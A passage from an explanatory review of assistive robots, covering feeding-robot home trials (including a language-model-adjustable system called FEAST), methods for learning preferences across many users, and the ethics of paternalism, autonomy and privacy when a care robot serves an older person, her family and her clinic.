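Jonathan Ko, one of the six and a co-author of the paper, then used the robot at home for two meals a day over five days. He is paralysed by a spinal cord injury. In five of the ten meals, the robot picked up at least 80% of the bites without him steering it, and in six it brought at least 80% of them to his mouth. An occupational therapist judged that he went from depending on others at meals to needing only someone on standby.

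The home caused problems that had not occurred on campus. Ko had a joystick near his mouth and often a laptop in front of him, which left the arm little room. Reflections from his forehead interfered with the face detector until a caregiver put a cap on him. In some light, the detector was so unreliable that he didn't want the arm to approach his face by itself. He steered the arm to his mouth instead, which took many separate movements. He then found a resting position from which turning one joint brought the fork to his mouth, so he needed only one button.

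Nanavati and colleagues had not anticipated that solution, and a robot that learned Ko's preferences from a fixed list of features would probably have missed it too. Ko found it because he could change the robot's positions and try out the results. This is good evidence for letting people adjust the robot themselves, though Ko did not want to control everything. When the researchers discussed letting him edit the robot's model of nearby obstacles, he told them, "Totally automate that."

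How much he valued the robot also depended on the occasion. With it, he ate dinner while watching television, ate alongside a caregiver, and fed himself while a caregiver did the laundry. He had also hoped to eat while working, but he types by dictation, which he can't do while chewing, and he had to keep watching the robot. He enjoyed using it more at dinner than at breakfast, when he was in a hurry. A robot that learned at dinner how much he likes feeding himself could therefore misjudge what he wants at breakfast.

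The researchers' presence also affected the results. They set up the robot, cut the food and took notes, and Ko said that if they hadn't been there, he would have worked and taken a bite every half hour. One caregiver said the robot could handle too few of the foods Ko likes. Ko expected his caregivers would prefer to feed him themselves if setting up the robot took too long, and he thought that would be reasonable.

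### Changing the robot by talking to it

Ko changed the robot's settings through menus. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *FEAST*, built a feeding robot that people can adjust in their own words. They first interviewed 21 people who need help with eating and sorted their requests into 46 types. Some requests conflicted. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it was close to the head, while another had a breathing tube and needed to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the next bite during meals with other people, while another said that pressing a switch and then waiting felt like losing control.

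The robot can feed people, hold a drink with a straw and wipe their mouths. The program for each skill is a behaviour tree, a branching set of steps with settings that can vary. For picking up a bite, three of the settings are:

- the speed, which can be low, medium or high
- how long the robot waits before continuing by itself, from 5 to 100 seconds
- whether it asks the user for confirmation.

The user speaks or types a request, and a language model, GPT-4o, translates it into changes to the behaviour trees. The system checks that each change has the right form and refers to existing steps and settings. If it doesn't, the model tries again, up to three times. The system then checks that any new value is within the permitted range. The only steps a request can add are a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a move back from the user. The robot can add a move back only from positions that the researchers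 have tested. The system rejects any change that fails these checks. Whether the change is accepted or rejected, the language model writes a short summary of the outcome for the user.

Suppose Marek says, "Stop asking me before you pick up each bite, and give me half a minute first." The model can turn off the request for confirmation and set the wait to 30 seconds. If he asks for a two-second wait, the system rejects the change because the minimum is five. He also can't have the robot learn to stir his tea, because that would require a new kind of step.

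These limits are designed to keep Marek's requests from making the robot unsafe, but they don't ensure that it does what he meant. If he says "slower" during a meal and the model slows the drinking straw instead of the fork, the change is within the permitted range and passes every check. He would have to notice the mistake in the summary or when he next takes a sip.

Users can also create their own signals. They record a few examples of a gesture and a few of other movements, and the language model writes a program to tell them apart. For meals with other people, one user chose a signal of holding their mouth open for a long time, because talking would have set off the standard open-mouth signal.

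By the researchers' count, FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 for Nanavati and colleagues' system. The comparison favours FEAST because its designers used those requests to guide their work. In January 2025, two people tested FEAST at home over five days. One has multiple sclerosis and the other a spinal cord injury, and both are co-authors of the paper. Each ate one meal alone, one in front of the television and one with other people. They adjusted the robot as they went and needed little help from the researchers. Both felt more independent and more in control than with a human caregiver, and one found it easier to explain preferences to the robot.

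FEAST takes some initiative during a meal. The user can say at the start what order to eat the food in, and a language model then chooses each bite. If the user doesn't press anything for 10 seconds, the robot picks up that bite. After a bite or a sip, it counts down another 10 seconds and then repeats the action. Silence is weak evidence of consent from someone who controls a device by voice or with their mouth, because they can't use it while chewing. But by default, FEAST asks the user to confirm before it brings the food closer, and then waits for an open mouth. If the user doesn't respond, the robot may pick up food but won't try to put it in their mouth.

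### Help that depends on the hardware

Learning more about a person doesn't help if the robot drops the food. *Kiri-Spoon* (Keely, Franco and colleagues, 2025) describes a soft spoon that curls around food as the robot picks it up and flattens again for eating. The researchers fitted it to Obi, a commercial feeding robot, and four people and a caregiver tried it at a centre for adults with physical disabilities. Without any new information about its users, the robot got food to their mouths more often than with an ordinary spoon, and participants found the two spoons about equally comfortable.

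According to Keely and colleagues, Obi and Neater Eater are the only well-known commercial feeding robots still on sale, and neither is widely used. However, one person interviewed for FEAST had used Winsford feeders, which are much older and simpler devices, for more than 20 years, until the second one stopped working. That is far longer than anyone has used any of the research robots, although it is only one person's experience.

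Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) note in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* that the use of feeding robots in restaurants remains largely unexplored. They asked six people with disabilities to imagine a restaurant meal and design a robot for it, but did not test a working robot. One participant said that when she is out with friends, she often only has a drink and takes her food home. The participants' designs called for a robot that responds to the other people at the table and does more than feed. These requirements would be hard to meet, because current systems still struggle with the lighting in one person's living room.

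### What the robots decided for themselves

The table compares the feeding trials by what the robot had to infer and what it did without a new command. It includes the two people who used the wearable sensors that time each bite at home.

| Trial | Users | Length | Main result | What the robot estimated or learned | What it did without a new command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, laboratory | 8 people | One session each | 99 of 100 attempts succeeded | Where the food and mouth were | Stopped if it detected a fault |
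| Park and colleagues, home | Henry Evans | 3 days | More than 130 feedings, all successful | Where the food and mouth were | Stopped if it detected a fault |
| Nanavati and colleagues, campus | 6 people | One meal each | 75% of pick-ups succeeded | Where the food and face were, and which fork movement suited the food | Nothing beyond the stage the user had approved |
| Nanavati and colleagues, home | Jonathan Ko | 5 days, 10 meals | At least 80% of bites picked up without steering in 5 meals | The same | Could continue to the next stage if he allowed it |
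| Jenamani and colleagues, home | 2 people | 5 days, 6 meals | Both felt more in control than with a caregiver | New settings, from what users asked for | Chose bites and continued after a countdown |
| Padmanabha and colleagues, home | 2 people | 12 bites each | Both found the timing appropriate | How soon the person would want a bite | Began and paused its approach |

None of these robots inferred a person's values from demonstrations, corrections or comparisons. The arm that fed Ko learned which movements pick up which foods, which would be just as useful for feeding someone else. FEAST came closer because it stored what each user wanted, but users had to tell it.

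The trials provide equally little evidence about unprompted help, because in every one the person had already decided to eat. The wearable sensors came closest to testing it, since they let the robot choose the moment for each bite. No robot in these trials laid the table or moved a laptop without being asked.

The teams that built the robots also ran the trials and collected the ratings. Evans, Ko and FEAST's two home users had all helped develop the systems they tested. Such collaboration improves the robots, and it led to Ko's improvised shortcut. But people who have spent years on a project may be more patient with the robot's failures than a new user would be, and may find it easier to use. The occupational therapist who tested FEAST had never used it before and also judged it better than a version without personalization. That slightly eases this concern, though the therapist did not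 depend on the robot for meals.

General-purpose robots could offer Ana more kinds of help, from fetching the milk to opening jars. The PR2 is one such robot, but the researchers tested it in Evans's home only on feeding him yogurt. Nanavati and colleagues also mention a mobile robot that spent weeks in a home and fed its user, but a person steered it. Its use there is evidence about what people can do with a robot's arm, but it didn't test whether the robot can tell when to help.

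Yang, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Live Life to Your Fullest*, propose a robot that would decide how much help an older person needs with drinking enough water. Depending on the person's abilities that day, it might give a spoken reminder or fetch the water. They note that robots that help physically usually do the whole task or none of it, and that research on adapting the amount of help is limited. Their robot is still a design, and they plan laboratory tests and long-term studies.

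Researchers could test unprompted help in Ana's home by having the same robot wait for requests in some weeks and act on its predictions in others. They would need to count how many moves the robot saved her and how many of its moves she had to undo, and ask her which weeks she preferred. The trial would have to be much longer than the feeding trials, which lasted five days at most, because the routine-learning program SLaTe-PRO needed 60 days of records from each simulated household.

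## Whose values the robot should follow in care

One morning Ana decides to skip her pills because they make her dizzy, and the robot detects that she hasn't opened the box. Her son has asked it to tell him whenever she misses a dose. Her clinic wants her to keep to the schedule, and the manufacturer has built in limits that nobody in the household can change. Even if the robot knew what each of them wanted, it might not know whose wishes to follow.

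Somebody has to decide whose reward function the robot should learn before the learning starts, because the learning methods don't settle this. If the robot learned from everyone who pushed its arm, it would learn a mixture of their preferences. Ana's weights for an upright cup, closeness to the table and speed were (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and her son's were (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Under the average of the two, the robot still carries her mug low and slowly. If her sister comes to stay and has the same weights as the son, the average of all three becomes (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The high, fast path then scores 0.76 and the low one 0.75, so the robot takes the high path, even though the mug is Ana's and she clearly prefers the low one.

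### One reward each, one for everybody, or a few

Manufacturers face a similar problem when they sell the same robot to thousands of people. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the options. A separate reward for each person requires many answers from everyone and leaves the manufacturer with as many control programs to test as it has customers. A single shared reward is much easier to test, but it tends to neglect people whose preferences are uncommon. Testing can be a legal requirement. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration treats powered leg exoskeletons for medical use as Class II prescription devices. Its requirements include software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, but these three don't determine whose preferences the software should serve.

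Their own method, PREC, learns a small number of representative rewards and assigns each person to one of them. The manufacturer chooses the number. People watch short clips of the robot moving and label each one good or bad, and the method then works in four steps:

1. It sets the labels aside and trains a neural network on everybody's clips to predict how the robot's state will change from one moment to the next. This produces a shared description of movement that labelling mistakes can't distort.
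2. It starts with a few candidate rewards built on that description, and assigns each person to the one that best explains their labels.
3. It retrains each reward, mainly on the labels of the people assigned to it. Everyone else's labels count for 5% as much, which keeps a small group's reward from depending on a handful of answers.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 eight times, then trains one control program for each reward.

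Suppose there are two candidate rewards and Ana has labelled three clips. The first reward gives her labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.504. The second gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.072. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she belongs to the first group is 0.504 / (0.504 + 0.072), or 0.875, so she gets the first control program.

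Kim and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users. Each user weighted three features differently, such as stable posture, regular gait and low energy use, and labelled 50 or 100 clips. The researchers measured users' average score for the resulting behaviour, the average among the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when scores are unequal. When the labels contained no mistakes, PREC with three or five rewards did better on all three measures than separate rewards, one shared reward and three earlier methods. This pattern largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

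The worst-off users still did much worse than average in some simulations. These scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are averages over versions with two, three and five rewards:

| Simulated robot | All users | Worst-off 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| One-legged hopper | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Even the last column, which averages the worst-off 30% of users, can hide a person with very unusual preferences. With 30 users, that group is nine people, so if one of them scored 0 instead of 0.5, the average would fall by only about 0.06. PREC also assigns everybody to a group, however badly the group's reward fits their labels. A manufacturer that cared about such people would have to look for them individually.

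In the hopper simulation, separate rewards did badly with 10 to 50 labels per person, but with 500 they had the highest average and geometric mean. The shared reward was at or near the top for the worst-off users when labels were few, then got sharply worse between 100 and 500 labels. Ana might give 500 answers over a year or two, but the manufacturer would still have to test a program made only for her. The simulation involved no real people or physical robots, and the scripted users' preferences never changed.

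PREC is for customers who each have their own robot, but in Ana's kitchen several people want different things from the same robot. One could apply the same welfare measures to the household, using the lowest individual score in place of the score for the worst-off 30%. The individual scores here are made up.

| What the robot does | Ana | Her son | Clinic | Average | Lowest | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
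| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Reminds Ana and tells nobody | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Tells her son | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.52 |

Telling Ana's son scores best on the average, and reminding Ana scores best on the other two measures. If only Ana's score counts, the robot should do nothing. Someone has to choose the measure and decide whose scores to include, and it is far from obvious that her son's relief should count as much as her say over what she swallows.

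### Acting for someone's good against their will

Paternalism means interfering with a person's autonomy against their will, for their own good. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) define robot-mediated paternalism as a robot's involvement in an action meant to benefit a user who doesn't know the action's aim or doesn't want it. They say "mediated" because a robot has no intentions of its own, and its behaviour comes from a design process that people lead. Both the aim and the way the robot pursues it can be paternalistic. For example, Ana might want help with her pills but object to the robot reporting on her.

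Ghosh and colleagues give a similar example. María lives alone after a stroke and refuses visits from a nurse. Her son Matthew, who lives hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. Ghosh and colleagues want mother and son to decide together, but don't say what should happen if the two can't agree.

The main argument for their position is that other people often assume a disability makes someone a poor judge of their own interests. If designers share that assumption, the robot will act on it every day. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre includes a test for a similar prejudice about age. Readers imagine a digital assistant that tells someone to put the wine back in the fridge and go to bed, or it will notify their family and physician. They then consider whether they would feel differently if the person were eighty. Few people would want a robot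 to report a 45-year-old who skipped a tablet, so anyone who wants it to report Ana needs a reason other than her age.

The definition is very broad, though. If the robot moves a rug so that Ana won't trip, and she doesn't know why, that counts as paternalism too. The definition would cover much of the unprompted help in this field, so calling an action paternalistic doesn't by itself show that it is wrong.

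Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, rank the values that can conflict. They wrote for a European project that was adapting a mobile robot, Care-O-bot, as a home companion. They list autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to realise one's choices), safety, privacy and social connectedness, and normally put autonomy first. If a sensor detects that a user has missed her tablets, they think it should alert her instead of a remote carer, and leave her free to take them or not. They reason that younger adults who are forgetful or unsteady on their feet keep the right to make their own mistakes, so an older person whose thinking is unimpaired should keep it too. If she would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, she should be able to switch off the robot's prompts to use it.

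One objection is that Ana's choices also affect her son, who may have to look after her if she falls ill. On this view, the more a carer gives up, the more say the carer should have. Sorell and Draper are not persuaded that autonomous older people necessarily overburden their carers, and they argue that a carer who wants to be told about a decision, or to veto it, should normally have to justify that. But they restrict their argument to people with moderate physical disability and nearly full cognitive function, so it covers Ana but gives less guidance for Marek, whose physical disability is severe.

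*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 older people, informal carers and paid carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. One case they discussed was Marie, a 78-year-old with leg ulcers. She is grateful when her robot reminds her about antibiotics but irritated when it reminds her to raise her leg. She also falsely tells her nurse that she is walking more, and the nurse can check the robot's records. Participants tended to agree that autonomy often comes first, except in some cases involving safety. They favoured persuasion and compromise, and thought that an agreement made before the robot arrived could help. The cases were invented, so people facing a real one, such as a son who has just found his mother on the floor, might feel differently.

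*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) treats autonomy as a fundamental need of older people. It divides autonomy into four parts: making decisions, pursuing one's own goals, controlling the technology, and managing one's actions responsibly among other people. Physical decline, cognitive decline and prejudice about age can reduce it. On this view, a robot that got Ana to take every pill by deciding for her would have deprived her of something she needs, even if her health improved. The paper cites research in which many older adults preferred systems that wait for a request. Some liked unprompted exercise reminders but insisted on being able to turn them off. People also wanted control over what their healthcare providers learned about them.

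Health is also a need, so calling autonomy a need doesn't show that it should take priority. But the two conflict less often than they seem to because, as An notes, a person can exercise autonomy by delegating. If Ana asks the robot to nag her, or to tell her son after three missed days, it carries out her decision when it does so. An reviewed research on conversational agents for older adults' health and found no study that explicitly addressed the fourth part of autonomy, which would cover her son's worries.

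### When memory loss or danger changes the answer

Even defenders of autonomy allow exceptions. Ghosh and colleagues accept that carers of people with dementia sometimes have to intervene for safety. Sorell and Draper think a robot should refuse a person's request to be dropped from a balcony, partly because it couldn't tell whether the person was competent to decide this. They also think a robot should sometimes report a fall against the person's wishes. In such cases the manufacturer has good reason to set limits that no user can remove, although Yang and colleagues found that a third party's involvement lowers people's sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy does.

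*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) argues more generally that interfering with someone's present choice can count as assistance if it makes her choose in line with her own goals and values, though such cases are probably rare. Suppose Ana wants above all to stay in her own home, and skipping a particular medicine could cause a stroke that would put her in a care home. A robot that pressed her to take the medicine would be serving her own plan for her life.

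It is hard for the robot to know Ana's plan well enough to overrule what she tells it. An unopened pill box looks the same whether she forgot, decided to skip a dose, or heard from her doctor that she should stop. A reminder isn't against her will if she forgot, but repeated reminders may be if she decided not to take the dose. The robot can ask her which it was, but someone with severe memory loss may give a different answer ten minutes later, and neither answer necessarily reflects a settled preference. Ghosh and colleagues describe autonomy as a continuum, so a person who can no longer manage her medicines may still be able to decide what to have for breakfast.

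The danger of a missed dose matters separately from Ana's memory. Hirsch (2023) explains in *Relational autonomy and paternalism* that when people think of autonomy as belonging to the individual, medical paternalism intrudes on the patient's own sphere, and the benefit to the patient has to justify it. Sorell and Draper set a high threshold of major harm, but add that a fall that is minor at 45 can be major at 90. A household robot can't judge the danger of most missed doses. The clinic could tell it in advance which ones matter, and Ana could agree with her son and the clinic on what should happen when she misses one. The robot might remind her once, offer to call the clinic after two missed days, and contact someone without asking only if she doesn't respond.

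Sorell and Draper suggest a similar agreement for robots that help with rehabilitation. Such an agreement works well until Ana changes her mind. If the robot holds her in June to what she agreed in January, it acts against her will, but if she can cancel at any time, her son can't rely on the agreement. Sorell and Draper's ranking implies that someone like Ana, whose thinking is clear, can cancel. For someone whose memory is failing, the earlier agreement may be the best evidence of what she values, which is a good reason to make one early.

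### What a robot has to watch

The robot knows about the missed pills only because it was watching the box. Programs that learn routines in order to anticipate needs rely on weeks of household records or on frequent camera images. Ana gives up privacy before the robot makes any useful predictions, because similar records would also show when she got up, whether she had a visitor and how much wine was left in the bottle.

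Sorell and Draper value privacy partly because people need to find out, without being watched, what they can still do. If Ana tries to lift a full kettle and can't, she may want to think about that before anyone else knows. They also distinguish between using information and sharing it. A robot that detects a flood can shut off the water and ask the resident what to do next, without telling anyone outside the home.

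In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) studied how people feel about a robot passing on personal information. In an online study, 200 people watched four videos and imagined being the person receiving coaching. In the videos, a robot with access to that person's activity tracker told a human coach what it had inferred, including exercise and a possible intimate encounter. It inferred the encounter partly from heart rate and a calendar entry for a "date night". The researchers varied whether the robot first explained its inferences to the person, whether it asked permission to share them, and whether it spoke up in the session unprompted. Participants rated how appropriately the robot treated privacy and how much they trusted it, both out of 7.

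| Explained its inferences | Asked permission | Spoke up unprompted | Privacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

Asking permission raised the privacy rating by about 1.6 points on average. The differences were about 0.4 for explaining and 0.2 for speaking up, and Nilgar and colleagues found neither effect significant. In the videos with a permission request, the person agreed to share everything, so the ratings were apparently higher because people cared about being asked, not because anything was kept private.

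The study can't show that unprompted behaviour is harmless, because it used only four of the eight possible combinations. The robot spoke up unprompted only when it either both explained and asked or did neither. The 0.2 points could therefore reflect a benefit from combining explanations with requests for permission, which might hide participants' dislike of it speaking up unprompted. The effect of asking could be distorted in the same way, but it is much larger, and participants ranked the robot's request for confirmation as the strongest influence on their judgement.

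Participants also knew from the start that the person had agreed to give the robot access to the tracker, so the results are about sharing data and provide little evidence about being watched at home. Half wanted the robot to ask before the session and again during it, and nearly all the others wanted it to ask only beforehand, in private. When the researchers asked whose robot it was, 97 people said the coach's, 86 said a third party's, and only six said it belonged to the person whose data it was sharing.
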